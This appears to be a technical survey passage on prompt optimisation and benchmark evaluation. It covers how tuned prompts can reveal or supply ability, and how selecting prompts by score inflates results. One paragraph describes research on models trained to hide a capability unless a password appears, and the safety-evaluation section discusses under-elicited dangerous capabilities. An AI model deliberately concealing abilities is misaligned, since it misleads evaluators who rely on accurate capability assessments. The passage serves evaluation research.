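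Tuned prompts suit a team that is choosing a model for one application, has labelled data from it, and will maintain the prompt. Shared prompts suit public leaderboards, comparisons of successive versions of a model, and products whose users write their own requests. To show that an optimiser works, researchers need to compare its prompts with both an untuned prompt and one carefully written by hand, because a one-line prompt is easy to improve on for some tasks.

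### Trade-offs between writing and searching

Some optimised prompts transfer to other models better than others. Lesort and colleagues moved optimised chess prompts between models in 49 combinations. Accuracy rose in 31, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. The prompt optimised for Flash Lite gave the largest gain on its own model but lowered the scores of five of the seven others. A prompt optimised for Jev 1.13, a much weaker system that picks from a list of legal moves, raised the scores of all seven models it was tried on. The researchers chose which prompts to transfer by their test scores on the same puzzles, so the results show how prompts carry over to new models but not to new puzzles. They did not run a comparable test of hand-written prompts.

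Optimised prompts are usually in plain language now, but their length makes them harder to check. Giummarra and colleagues found that the skill SkillOpt produced for MATH-500 with DeepSeek mixed general advice with facts from particular training problems, including one about distances in a regular octahedron. *From Instruction to Output* (2026), a survey of prompting for text generation, also says that optimisation makes prompts less interpretable, though it improves reproducibility. The survey recommends manual design for specialised tasks with little data.

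Anyone can rerun a published prompt, whether a person or an optimiser wrote it. Repeating the search that produced an automatic prompt is harder, and repeating a person's drafting process is harder still. When Giummarra and colleagues repeated their four Qwen searches, three returned a different prompt or skill. *SPLICE* (2026), a paper on another optimiser, lists details that researchers often fail to report, such as the seed prompt, parsing rules, model version, data splits and number of candidates.

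| | Hand-written template | Automatically optimised template |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled data | None for a first draft; a probe split for revisions | Usually 100 items or more, in addition to the test split |
| Cost | The author's time; short prompts are cheap to run | Under $10 per search in the HELM study, up to 40 hours on a local computer; demonstrations make every later query longer |
| Readability | Usually short, and the author can explain each line | Often long, sometimes with leftovers from training items |
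| Transfer between models | Depends on which models the author piloted it on | Unpredictable; some prompts help most models and others harm them |
| Reproducibility | Others can rerun the prompt but not the drafting | Others can rerun the prompt and the search, but the search may return a different prompt |

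## Whether a tuned prompt reveals an ability or supplies it

A prompt search can raise a model's score on new items by finding a template that helps the model use knowledge or skill it already has, or one that supplies information about the answers that the model lacked. Both kinds of gain look the same in a table of results.

### The distinction in five cases

A template **reveals** an ability if the model answers items correctly using what it learned in training, and the template adds only what a capable person would need to know before taking the test. It **supplies** the ability if it contains information about the answers that would also help someone who lacked the ability. That information may come from the labelled items or from the language model that wrote the template, which is often stronger than the model being evaluated.

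To tell whether a tuned template reveals an ability or supplies it, we can imagine giving the template to a fluent reader who lacks the ability and has to guess. Any improvement in that reader's guesses comes from the template. Here are five lines that an optimiser might add to the prompt for the yes-or-no questions about short passages.

| Added line | What it contributes | Does the score still describe the model? |
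|---|---|---|
| "Answer with only yes or no." | The answer format | Yes |
| "Reason step by step before answering." | Room for the model's own working | Yes, when it writes out its reasoning |
| "If the passage does not mention the matter, answer no." | A rule of the task | Depends on whether the benchmark is testing knowledge of the rule |
| "When in doubt, answer no, because most answers are no." | The most common answer | Only in part |
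| "The museum has no café." | An answer | No, for that item |

If the scorer accepts only "yes" and "no", a model that guesses in full sentences scores zero, and the same model scores about 50 percent once the prompt gets it to use the right format. Only the part of the score above the level of guessing shows reading ability, so a rise from 0 to 50 percent after a format fix shows none.

The rule is the hardest case. Whoever labelled the passages decided that the answer is "no" when a passage is silent, and a model can't work that out by reading well. Leaving the rule out lowers the score of a model that reads well, so stating it reveals reading ability. But sometimes the rule is what the benchmark tests. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) optimised a prompt for deciding whether a statement is hearsay under US law. The seed prompt only asked GPT-4.1 Mini to decide. After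 two rounds, the optimiser model, GPT-5, had added a six-step legal test to the prompt, including a list of common purposes that don't make a statement hearsay.

A model that does well under that prompt can apply a written legal test, but its score no longer shows whether it knew the test beforehand. That should matter to the designer of a legal knowledge benchmark, though it might not matter to a law firm. The procedure also hardly helped on new items. Accuracy on 25 validation items rose from 76 to 96 percent, but the number of correct answers on the 49 test items rose only from 35 to 36.

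A prompt that states the most common answer is easier to judge. If 60 percent of the answers to a set of yes-or-no questions are "no", saying so in the prompt lets a model that guesses score 60 percent instead of 50 without reading any better. Such hints can look like advice. For example, the instruction never to accept "unknown" in the liar puzzles helped because "unknown" was rarely the right answer.

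A template that contains answers to test items raises the score on those items. This can happen when an author takes demonstrations from the test set, or when an optimiser receives test items as feedback. Mitra and Mahmud deliberately tested the second case, using an earlier version of their optimiser and 64 hearsay test items. The number of correct answers rose from 44 to 47 when the test items were held out, and to 61 when the optimiser received them as feedback.

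### Why a clean test split is not enough

Keeping test items away from the optimiser prevents the last of these problems, but it doesn't stop a prompt from exploiting the most common answer. If the training and test items come from the same source, "no" will be the usual answer in both, and a prompt that favours it will score higher even on unseen test items. The gain would recur on further items from that source, but it isn't an improvement in reading.

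A clean test split measures how well a prompt works on new items of the same kind. Testing whether the correct answers came from the model or the tuned prompt requires a different experiment, in which the model is known to lack the ability. Researchers worked this out in factual probing, which uses prompts to test what facts a model has stored.

In factual probing, the probe is the prompt itself and is unrelated to a probe split. In research on the inner workings of models, a probe is usually a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations, for instance to predict whether a word is the subject of its sentence. Researchers in that field had already faced the same difficulty, since a classifier can learn the task from its own training data instead of detecting information already in the model's activations.

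### From LAMA to tuned prompts

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced the LAMA benchmark. Each fact in it has a subject, a relation and an object, such as Dante, place of birth, Florence. Each relation has one hand-written template, so for this fact the model is given "Dante was born in" followed by a blank. By the paper's definition, the model knows the fact if it fills the blank correctly. The part of LAMA that later studies used most covers 41 relations from the database Wikidata, with up to 1,000 facts each.

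Petroni and colleagues noticed that other wordings sometimes worked better. They therefore described the scores as a lower bound on a model's knowledge, because a model that fails to produce a fact with one template might produce it with another.

In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) tried to raise the bound. They searched Wikipedia for sentences that mention both the subject and the object of a known fact and turned the connecting words into templates. They also paraphrased templates by translating them into German and back. They chose among the resulting templates using a set of facts that did not overlap with LAMA.

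The model BERT ranked Intel first when given "DirectX is developed by", but correctly ranked Microsoft first when given "DirectX is created by". Using the best single template for each relation raised the smaller BERT model's accuracy from 31.1 to 34.1 percent, and a weighted combination of templates raised it to 39.6 percent. Jiang and colleagues presented this as a tighter lower bound on what the model knows.

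Jiang and colleagues also reported that always giving the most common answer for each relation would score 22.0 percent, because one answer dominates some relations. For example, more than half of the people in the native-language relation speak French. When they gave every distinct answer equal weight, this baseline fell to 2.2 percent.

AutoPrompt, which searches over individual tokens, then reached 42.2 percent. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, raised this to 48.6 percent with OptiPrompt, which replaces the template's words with vectors and adjusts them by gradient descent on about 800 training facts per relation. If the lower-bound argument still held, BERT would have stored at least 48.6 percent of the facts in LAMA.

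Zhong and colleagues doubted this. The argument assumes that a prompt can't learn anything about John Donne's birthplace from the birthplaces of other people. To test the assumption, they fitted two simple classifiers to the training facts, neither of which contained a language model. The first always gives the most common answer for the relation. The second, a naive Bayes classifier, also uses the words in the subject's name. For a relation r and a name made up of words w₁, w₂ and so on, it picks the answer o that maximises

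P(o | r) · Πᵢ P(o | wᵢ)

The first classifier got 17.3 percent of the LAMA facts right and the second 24.6 percent, although no LAMA fact appeared in the training data. The naive Bayes classifier had learned, for instance, that anything with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA and that Chevrolet makes the Chevrolet Impala.

### The random-weights control

These classifiers show that the training data contains usable patterns. To test whether a prompt could use those patterns, Zhong and colleagues tuned prompts on networks with BERT's architecture but random weights. These networks have stored no facts, so any correct answers must come from the tuning.

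On a slightly reduced version of LAMA, OptiPrompt scored 50.8 percent with the trained BERT and 19.9 percent with the random one. The hand-written templates scored 30.6 percent with the trained model. So a prompt search could get correct answers to about a fifth of the questions from a network that had no stored facts.

The difference between revealing an ability and supplying it is clearer in the results for single relations than in the average. The table gives accuracy in percent on the full benchmark.

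| Relation | Hand-written template | Mined or paraphrased | OptiPrompt | OptiPrompt, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country of citizenship | 0.0 | 41.5 | 47.1 | 10.0 |
| Capital | 62.1 | 62.1 | 61.3 | 0.0 |
| Genre | 0.8 | 16.8 | 63.6 | 55.3 |
| Continent | 25.4 | 16.9 | 86.3 | 72.3 |

For citizenship, the hand-written template is "[name] is ___ citizen". The natural completion is an adjective such as "Norwegian", but the reference answers are names of countries. Changing the template to "[name] is a citizen of ___" raises accuracy from zero to 41.5 percent. BERT already had the knowledge, but the original template didn't elicit it. For capitals, there is no common answer to exploit, the random network scores zero, and tuning doesn't help. For genre, a network with no knowledge of music can achieve most of the tuned score.

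The continent relation shows both effects. Antarctica is the right answer to 72 percent of its questions, and the random network scores 72.3 percent by giving that answer. With the trained model, the tuned prompt also produces "Antarctica" for Snowdon, a mountain in Wales. But the hand-written template was also flawed, because it didn't specify a continent. BERT completed "Snowdon is located in" with "Wales", which is true but isn't a continent. On the 270 continent facts that are hard to guess from the training data, OptiPrompt still raised accuracy from 3.0 to 50.7 percent.

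Zhong and colleagues split the whole benchmark this way. They called a fact easy if either the naive Bayes classifier or a BERT model with randomly reset weights, then fully trained on the tuning data, could predict it, and hard if neither could.

| | Easy facts | Hard facts |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written templates | 41.5 | 24.3 |
| Mined or paraphrased | 47.0 | 25.6 |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2 | 26.7 |
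| OptiPrompt | 75.6 | 33.0 |

Compared with the hand-written templates, AutoPrompt gained 26.7 points on the easy facts and only 2.4 on the hard ones, while OptiPrompt gained 34.1 and 8.7. Much of the apparent progress in measuring BERT's knowledge was on facts that can be guessed from the training data, but some of it was probably real. Zhong and colleagues note that they can't rule out subtler patterns in that data that help predict the hard facts.

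The difference between 50.8 and 19.9 is not a measure of BERT's knowledge, because BERT may have learned many of the facts that a guesser also gets right. The control can also miss information that a prompt supplies. AutoPrompt scored 0.0 percent with random weights, but with the trained model it found prompts for six relations that produced the most common answer more than 95 percent of the time. Its prompt for the position a person held contains the words "explorers voting municipal" and "consecrated", and BERT predicted "bishop" every time. The control missed this because a random network has no associations with "consecrated" that a search could use.

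Readable prompts can have the same effect. LAMA's own template for that relation is "[name] has the position of ___", and BERT answered "bishop" to 9.5 percent of the questions. One of the paraphrases that Jiang and colleagues selected adds the word "a" before the blank, and the figure rose to 50.9 percent, nearly twice the true share. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *GFLOWPO*, try to limit overfitting by favouring prompts that a reference language model finds plausible:

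p(z | D, M) ∝ p(D | z) · p_ref(z | M)

Here z is the prompt, D the training items and M the instructions given to the reference model. The second factor would penalise "explorers voting municipal" but hardly penalise the extra "a", which makes the sentence more natural. Their tuned prompts averaged 78.7 percent on six classification tasks, compared with 65.2 for manual prompts. Accuracy alone can't show how much of that 13.5-point gain came from ability the prompts supplied.

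The random-weights control is hard to use on current models. Outsiders can't reset the weights of a commercial model, and a random network could not follow a prompt in plain English, so it would fail whatever the prompt contained. But the reasoning behind the control still applies. An evaluator can train a simple classifier on the tuning items and measure its accuracy on the test items, or weight all answers equally, as Jiang and colleagues did. An evaluator can also test the tuned prompt on items where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. If the prompt has only taught the model to prefer "no", accuracy will fall on items whose answer is "yes".

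### What item-level results add

Mitra and Mahmud built an optimiser that records which answers change from wrong to right, and which from right to wrong, after each revision of the prompt. They ran it on five benchmarks covering law, general knowledge, instruction following, mathematics and privacy, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini answering the questions. Of 19 runs, 17 returned an edited prompt.

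In those 17 runs, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the validation items and 5.2 points on the test items, so about two thirds of the gain carried over. The validation figure is probably too high because GPT-5 could read the validation items whose answers had changed between right and wrong, and most runs chose the final prompt by its validation score. Validation accuracy improved in twelve runs, but in three of those, test accuracy fell by one item.

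Since the optimiser had access to so many items, it might have copied some into its prompts. Mitra and Mahmud searched each final prompt for any run of eight words that also occurred in the benchmark's data. Sixteen of the 19 prompts had none, and the matches in the other three were only a stock mathematical phrase or a pattern of true-or-false options.

The check rules out word-for-word copying of any significant length. It can't detect paraphrases, and the only protection against those was an instruction to GPT-5 not to reuse a scenario even with the names changed. It also can't detect the kinds of information that caused problems in LAMA. For example, neither "Most answers are no" nor the six-step hearsay test contains any benchmark text.

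Counting the items gained and lost helps to interpret a change in score. On IFBench, which tests whether a reply obeys explicit constraints, the new prompt told GPT-4.1 Mini to list the constraints, plan a reply and check it before answering. The model gained 12 items and lost 2, rising from 18 to 28 correct out of 42. These instructions wouldn't help a model that couldn't follow the constraints, so most of this gain looks like revealed ability. The hearsay prompt gained 7 test items and lost 6, which suggests that it changed how the model decided without improving its accuracy. Some of these changes are noise, but probably not most, since only one result changed when Mitra and Mahmud reran an unchanged prompt on the 42 IFBench items.

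### When a weak prompt hides an ability

The 0.0 percent on citizenship is an example of under-elicitation, where the evaluator concludes that a model lacks an ability because the prompt didn't elicit it. Larger models and better prompts haven't removed the problem. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) tested models with many differently worded prompts per fact and found that the models held more knowledge than even the best single template revealed.

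*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes encoding a fact from knowing it. A model has encoded a fact if it reproduces the fact in at least one context, such as the original source text cut off just before the answer. It knows the fact if it answers correctly however the question is phrased, including when the question is reversed. A single prompt may miss a fact that the model has encoded but does not know in this sense.

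However, counting a success under any prompt can overstate the model's ability. Suppose one prompt for the passage questions always produces "yes" and another always produces "no". For every item, one of them is right, so the model would appear to read perfectly. The more prompts an evaluator tries, the more important it is to know what score guessing would achieve.

Demonstrations can also prevent under-elicitation. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) used solved examples when querying models for facts and described them as a way to clarify the question, not to teach the model. That description is fair when "Dante: Florence" shows that the answer should be a city rather than a country. But if four of five examples have the answer "bishop", they also give the model the most common answer.

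Testing directly for under-elicitation requires a model known to have a hidden ability. *The Elicitation Game* evaluates elicitation techniques on models trained to hide a capability unless the prompt contains a password. If a technique brings out nothing from such a model, it has missed an ability the model has. The random-weights control tests for the opposite error, in which a technique gets correct answers from a network that has no ability to reveal. The paper also notes that people have repeatedly discovered capabilities that earlier evaluations missed, sometimes long after a model's release.

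### Guidance on elicitation

Organisations that test models for dangerous capabilities worry most about under-elicitation. In its guidelines, the evaluation group METR (2024) recommends improving the model's prompts, tools and training on a set of development tasks, then testing the model on separate tasks. In its example evaluation protocol, METR warns that results can easily mislead without a deliberate effort at elicitation.

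The guidelines sort failures by how easy they are to repair:

- **Spurious failures** have a simple fix that works on almost any task. Examples are refusals, formatting errors and bugs that cut off the instructions.
- **Real failures** have no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept.
- **Tradeoffs** have an easy fix for one kind of task that may do harm on another. A model that checks every step may run out of its token budget, but a model that checks less may make mistakes.

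METR makes a distinction similar to the one between revealing and supplying an ability when it discusses failures caused by missing knowledge. Such a failure is spurious if the missing information could be added as the same text in every task's prompt, such as today's date or an explanation of the tools. If the model needs a hint specific to one task, the failure is real, and the evaluator should leave it in the test results.

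Evaluators should keep working on the development tasks until the spurious failures are gone and they have worked on all the major problems, or at least the five biggest. A development score well above the test score is a sign of overfitting. Evaluators then declare that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically, and ideally another team tries to prove them wrong.

METR's recommendations allow an evaluator who finds a spurious failure on a test task to fix it and rerun the task, or to count the run as a success. This would be test leakage on a leaderboard, but it makes sense if the purpose is to estimate what a determined user could get from the model. It does leave a lot to the evaluator's judgement. METR describes the recommendations as informed guesses and had not yet carried out a full evaluation by this method when it made them.

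The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has a checklist for elicitation experiments that calls for a baseline, a pilot study, precautions against data leakage, and reports of negative as well as positive results. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have. Elicitation can include tools and several attempts per question, so better wording alone shouldn't be expected to improve performance as much. AISI also tries to match its elicitation effort to the people it is concerned about, who differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing resources.

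The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted a guide to benchmark evaluations, NIST AI 800-2, and invited comments on it until 31 March 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union that includes the UK and the US, built on that draft in July. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts both manual and automatic prompt revision, but warns that elicitation can miss capabilities or overfit.

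The Network advises evaluators to use a handful of items for exploration, most of the rest for tuning, and a separate set of perhaps 20 to 30 percent for the final result, without looking at that set during tuning. It calls tuning on the items used for the reported result one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It also asks evaluators to record every setting they tried and why they discarded it. Scoring should always be the same for all models, but prompts may differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do.

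However, the Network defines elicitation as "unlocking or enhancing" a model's abilities, and AISI uses nearly the same words. Unlocking an ability means revealing it, but enhancing could include supplying it. Neither document asks for anything like a random-weights control, so an evaluator could follow all of this advice and still not know whether a prompt had revealed an ability or supplied it.

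### Why underestimating costs more in a safety evaluation

This vagueness matters less in a safety evaluation than in a study of what a model knows. If a malicious user could easily write the same helpful instructions, the danger is about the same whether the instructions reveal an ability or supply it. The more important question is whether that user would have the information in the prompt. Many people could write a general procedure for planning an attack. But if the prompt contains the one technical detail that makes an attack work, a high score mostly shows what someone with that detail could do.

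The costs of the two errors also differ. Suppose an evaluator gives probability p to the claim that a model has a dangerous capability. Wrongly treating it as safe costs U, and wrongly treating it as dangerous costs O, in unnecessary safeguards or a delayed release. Precautions have the lower expected cost when

p · U > (1 − p) · O, or p > O / (U + O)

If missing a capability would be 20 times as bad as a false alarm, precautions are worthwhile once the probability that the model has the capability exceeds 1/21, or about 5 percent. A low score under a casually written prompt may not bring the probability below that level, because the prompt could be at fault. The evaluator has to try hard to elicit the capability and fail before a low score is reassuring.

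In a product comparison, the two errors are closer in size. A company that underestimates one model or overestimates another ends up with the worse of the two and loses the difference in quality between them. If U equals O, the threshold is 50 percent. The company can limit its tuning to what it would do in practice, and it has no reason to object to a prompt that supplies the company's own business rules. It should be more careful with a prompt that exploits the most common answer, because such a prompt will keep working only as long as customers keep asking questions in the same proportions.

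## Why choosing a prompt by its score inflates the score

A tuned prompt can reveal a real ability and still have a reported score that is too high. When someone tries several templates on the same labelled items and keeps the highest-scoring one, its score is on average higher than it would be on new items. This difference is the selection optimism, and it arises even if no test item appears in a prompt.

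### How luck gets into the winning score

Suppose two templates would each score 70 percent on every possible item, but the evaluator has only 200 items. On these, one template scores 73 percent and the other 68, because the sample is small and the templates fail on different items. The evaluator keeps the first template and reports 73 percent. If the scores had been reversed, the evaluator would have kept the second template and still reported 73 percent.

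A template's score on a finite set of items differs from its expected score by a random error that is zero on average. A template whose error happens to be positive is more likely to come first, so the winner's score on those items tends to be too high. The error depends on how well the template happens to match those particular items, so on new items the winner's error is again zero on average.

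Luck has the most influence on which template wins when the templates are about equally good. Choosing the top scorer is still sensible in that case, but its score is unreliable. If one template is 20 points better than the rest, it wins whether or not it is lucky, and its score needs hardly any correction.

Statisticians call this inflation the winner's curse. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) credits the idea to Harrison and March (1984) and Smith and Winkler (2006). The paper studies harder cases, such as assigning refugees to cities, where nobody can observe how a refugee would have fared in a different city and researchers have to estimate it with a statistical model. Errors in that model can inflate a policy's estimated benefit even when researchers use one dataset to choose the policy and another to evaluate it.

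Separate data is enough to remove the inflation when there is a finite set of options and a plain average gives an unbiased score for each. Choosing a prompt usually meets these conditions, since the evaluator can run any template on any item. A judge model with predictable quirks would be an exception, because a template that benefits from them would also score too high on new items.

### How large the inflation can be

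In this section, M is the number of templates, not the model, and k is the number of items. Suppose all M templates have the same true accuracy p. The standard deviation of the score on a single item is σ = √(p(1 − p)). A template's score on k items is then p + Zᵢ, where the error Zᵢ is roughly normal with mean 0 and standard deviation s = σ/√k. The winner's score exceeds p by the largest of the Zᵢ. To bound the average of that maximum, take any positive number t:

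exp(t · E[max Zᵢ]) ≤ E[exp(t · max Zᵢ)] ≤ Σ E[exp(t · Zᵢ)] = M · exp(t²s²/2)

The first step is Jensen's inequality, which applies because the exponential curve bends upwards. The second holds because the largest of several positive numbers can't exceed their sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

E[max Zᵢ] ≤ (ln M)/t + ts²/2

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2 ln M)/s, and substituting that value gives

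E[max Zᵢ] ≤ s√(2 ln M) = σ√(2 ln M / k)

*The Price of Choosing Examples* (Li and Long, 2026) gives this expression for the approximate improvement an evaluator would seem to find among M equally good prompts.

With 20 templates, 200 items and 70 percent accuracy, σ is about 0.458, s is about 0.032 and √(2 ln 20) is about 2.45, so the formula gives an upper bound of 0.079, or about 8 points. If the errors are independent and normal, the largest of the 20 is on average 1.87 standard deviations above zero, which makes the expected inflation about 6 points. An evaluator who reported the winner's score would typically claim 76 percent for a template whose true accuracy is 70 percent.

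The formula overshoots more when there are few candidates. For four candidates, it gives 1.67 standard deviations, but the true value is 1.03 (Hu and Tang, 2026, *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*). The table therefore uses the exact expected maximum to show the inflation in points for equally good templates with 70 percent accuracy and independent errors.

| | 50 items | 200 items | 1,000 items | 10,000 items |
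|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 templates | 6.7 | 3.3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 20 templates | 12.1 | 6.1 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 100 templates | 16.3 | 8.1 | 3.6 | 1.1 |

Four times as many items halve the inflation. Five times as many templates, from 20 to 100, raise it by only a third.

### Templates that fail on the same items

The errors in the 20 scores tend to be correlated, because an item that is hard under one template tends to be hard under the others. If the sample contains many hard items, all 20 scores fall together. This shared error doesn't affect which template scores highest, and it averages to zero over repeated samples, so only the part of the error that differs between templates contributes to selection optimism.

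An evaluator can estimate that part by counting disagreements. Suppose any two of the equally good templates disagree on a fraction d of the items, meaning that one gets the item right and the other gets it wrong. The expected inflation is then

c_M · √(d / 2k)

where c_M is the expected maximum of M independent standard normal draws, or 1.87 for 20 templates. Independent errors at 70 percent accuracy would mean disagreement on 42 percent of items, which gives the 6 points calculated above. If the templates disagree on only 10 percent of items, the inflation falls to about 3 points.

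In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) measured how often pairs of image classifiers were both right or both wrong on the same image. They tested 66 classifiers on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. The average pair agreed in this way on 85 percent of the images, compared with the 62 percent expected if their errors had been independent. Results from different prompts for one language model might well agree even more, since the model's knowledge stays the same.

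### Repeated rounds and selection capacity

A search usually builds its list of candidates as it goes, by scoring a few templates, editing the winner, and scoring the edits on the same items. With four candidates per round and three rounds, the evaluator scores only 12 templates. But the winner of each round determines which templates appear in the next, so the final template could have been any of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. How much luck can inflate the final score depends on that larger number.

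Li and Long generalise this with a quantity they call selection capacity, κ. It measures how strongly the choices made during a search depend on the items used for scoring. The unit is the nat, which is the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. A choice among M fixed templates has a capacity of at most ln M, and the capacities of successive rounds add up. Three rounds with four candidates each therefore have a capacity of up to 3 ln 4, or 4.16 nats, the same as one choice among 64. For scores between 0 and 1,

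expected selection optimism ≤ √(κ / 2k)

This is the earlier formula with σ set to its maximum of one half and ln M replaced by κ. Scoring a round on items that no other round uses does not increase κ, nor does reformatting the winning prompt without looking at the items again.

Capacity grows quickly over a long sequence of small decisions. Choosing once from a fixed list of 100 templates, scored on 1,000 items, has a capacity of 4.6 nats and a bound of about 5 points. A search of 100 rounds on the same items, with one decision per round to keep or discard an edit, has a capacity of up to 100 ln 2, or 69 nats, and a bound of about 19 points. Mania and colleagues likewise describe a possible error that grows with the square root of ln M for M candidates fixed in advance, but that can grow with the square root of M in the worst case when the search reacts to earlier scores. They found that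 real benchmarks stay well short of the worst case, partly because the candidates resemble one another.

Evaluators can easily overlook some choices when they add up capacity. They might, for instance, use the labelled items to cut 64 templates to a shortlist, then count only the final choice from the shortlist. Li and Long simulated an extreme version, in which the shortlist contained only the winner. When they ignored the shortlisting step, a bound meant to hold 95 percent of the time held in 57 percent of trials with 64 candidates and almost never with 1,024.

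Choosing which items to report is even worse. From a large enough pool, an evaluator can pick k items that a mediocre template happens to get right and report a perfect score. A correction that depends only on the number of items would have to be uselessly large to guard against this.

### Testing the formula on banking questions

In November 2026, Li and Long published a test of the formula on Banking77, in which a model sorts messages from online-banking customers into 77 categories. They combined four instructions, four rules for retrieving demonstrations and four layouts into 64 prompt recipes, and ran them with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and GPT-4.1-mini. In each trial, they drew 2 to 64 of the recipes and 16 to 256 questions from a pool of 256, and selected the recipe with the fewest errors. They then compared that recipe's error rate on the drawn questions with its error rate on 1,024 separate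 questions (512 for GPT-4.1-mini). They ran 400 trials per model for each of 30 combinations of recipe count and question count, or 24,000 trials in total.

The mean gap grew roughly in proportion to √(ln M / k), as the theory predicts, with a slope of 0.14 for both models, compared with 0.71 for the bound. With 64 recipes and 64 questions, the mean gap was 2.3 points for Qwen and 2.8 for GPT-4.1-mini, while the bound was 18 points.

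This large margin has several causes. The bound uses the variance of a coin flip, but the winning recipes were right almost 90 percent of the time, and scores vary less at that accuracy. Using the lower variance and the exact expected maximum reduces the 18 points to about 9. The rest of the difference must come mainly from the recipes themselves, which shared many of their errors and were not equally good. Qwen's error rate ranged from 9 to 37 percent, so many of the 64 recipes had almost no chance of winning by luck. When Li and Long simulated equally good candidates with independent errors, the average gap reached 48 to 86 percent of the bound.

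The 18 points are therefore an upper limit for any set of 64 recipes rather than an estimate for this one, and subtracting them from a reported score would correct it far too much. The average gap of 2 or 3 points is not a general correction either, since another set of prompts could be closer in quality or share fewer errors. The gap also varied between trials, and in one trial in twenty it was more than 7 points.

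All the trials for a model used the same pool of 256 questions and the same separate set. If one set were easier than the other, every gap would be off by the same amount, plausibly a point or two. That error would affect the 2.3 and 2.8 figures, but not the finding that the gap grows with the number of recipes.

Li and Long also chose the instruction, the retrieval rule and the layout one after another, using the same 64 questions each time. The inflation built up but remained small. The mean gap after one, two and three rounds was 0.4, 0.5 and 1.5 points for Qwen and 1.1, 1.1 and 1.9 points for GPT-4.1-mini.

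### The best of 36 prompts

Researchers can also use existing test results to estimate how large a gain chance alone would produce. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, published in the same month, does this for prompts meant to help the group on which a model does worst. In one of its benchmarks, CivilComments, the model judges whether an online comment is toxic. Each group contains the comments that mention one of eight identities, such as a religion or a gender. A prompt's score is its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on toxic and on harmless comments) in the group where that accuracy is lowest.

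The researchers compared 36 prompts with the seed prompt on Gemma 3 12B. Optimisers had produced 25 of them, and the other 11 were one-line edits of the seed. The best prompt scored 1.9 points higher than the seed.

To find the chance baseline, they resampled the test comments with replacement 4,000 times and calculated every prompt's gain over the seed in each sample. They then subtracted each prompt's observed gain, so that its gains centred on zero as if it were no better than the seed. The largest of the 36 centred gains averaged 2.7 points across the samples, and it equalled or exceeded the observed 1.9 points in about three quarters of them. Because every prompt was scored on the same samples, the method preserves the prompts' tendency to fail on the same items. The simulation by Giummarra and colleagues for GEPA and SkillOpt did not preserve this tendency.

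Scoring a prompt by its lowest-scoring group raises the chance baseline, because each group contains only part of the test set and taking the minimum over groups is another selection among noisy numbers. On all three benchmarks in the study, this baseline was about three times the baseline for balanced accuracy on the whole test set.

A gain can also pass this check. On MultiNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence contradicts another, the best of 33 prompts gained 3.8 points, compared with a chance baseline of 1.4. Chance alone produced a gain that large in fewer than 2 percent of samples.

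The researchers then took four optimised prompts that had significantly improved the score of the group that did worst under the seed prompt. Two were from MultiNLI and two from a test of toxic comments in six languages. When the researchers ran these prompts unchanged on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-235B, none of the four gains held on either model, and three of the eight results were significant losses.

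Selection optimism can't explain those losses, because luck that doesn't recur shrinks a gain towards zero without turning it into a loss. The prompts had probably adapted to Gemma's particular mistakes. A gain that beats chance for one model is therefore weak evidence of a gain for another.

### Loops that keep whatever scores higher

In October 2026, Hu and Tang studied what happens when a search uses the same items for many rounds. In their main experiments, a language model produced four rewrites of its own instruction each round, and the loop kept the best one if it scored higher than the current instruction. The tasks came from TREC (sorting questions by type), Banking77 and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). Hu and Tang also measured accuracy on 600 items that the loop never used.

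In a preregistered study with small Qwen2.5 models, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on 16 selection items than on the 600 items, depending on the task and model. With 256 selection items, the difference was 1 to 5 points. In the Banking77 loops that used 16 selection items, the selection score rose by an average of 12.5 points, while accuracy on the 600 items fell by 0.6 points. These gaps are similar to the 5 to 20 points between training and test accuracy that OPRO's developers often saw.

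Most rewrites after the first round were harmful, which makes the problem worse. Suppose a rewrite is really 3 points worse than the current instruction, and the measured difference has a standard error of 3 points. The loop accepts the rewrite only if random error favours it by more than 3 points, which happens about 16 percent of the time. In those cases the error averages 4.6 points, so the loop records an average gain of 1.6 points for a rewrite that is 3 points worse. This can happen even with one candidate per round.

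The inflation did not grow indefinitely. Once a lucky instruction has been selected, a new one has to beat its inflated score, so the loop may reject both lucky candidates and real improvements. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. Their results are consistent with it, since replacements for an already selected instruction overstated their gains by less than a model with fresh items would predict, but Hu and Tang did not isolate the cause.

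They found the same kind of overstatement in the validation scores of GEPA and MIPROv2, with Qwen3.5-4B as the task model. The table shows GEPA's gains in points after 1,000 runs of the model, each on a single item, with 16 probe items.

| Task | Gain on the 16 probe items | Gain on 600 unused items |
|---|---|---|
| TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 |

With 256 probe items, the two gains differed by at most 3 points. MIPROv2's largest overstatement was about 7 points, again with 16 items.

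GEPA's real improvement on TREC was about 19 points regardless of how many probe items it used. A small probe split lets the optimiser try many more candidates for the same budget, which may make up for the noisier comparisons. MIPROv2 chose from a largely fixed set of instructions, and its real gain on TREC rose from 5.8 points with 16 probe items to 11.4 with 256.

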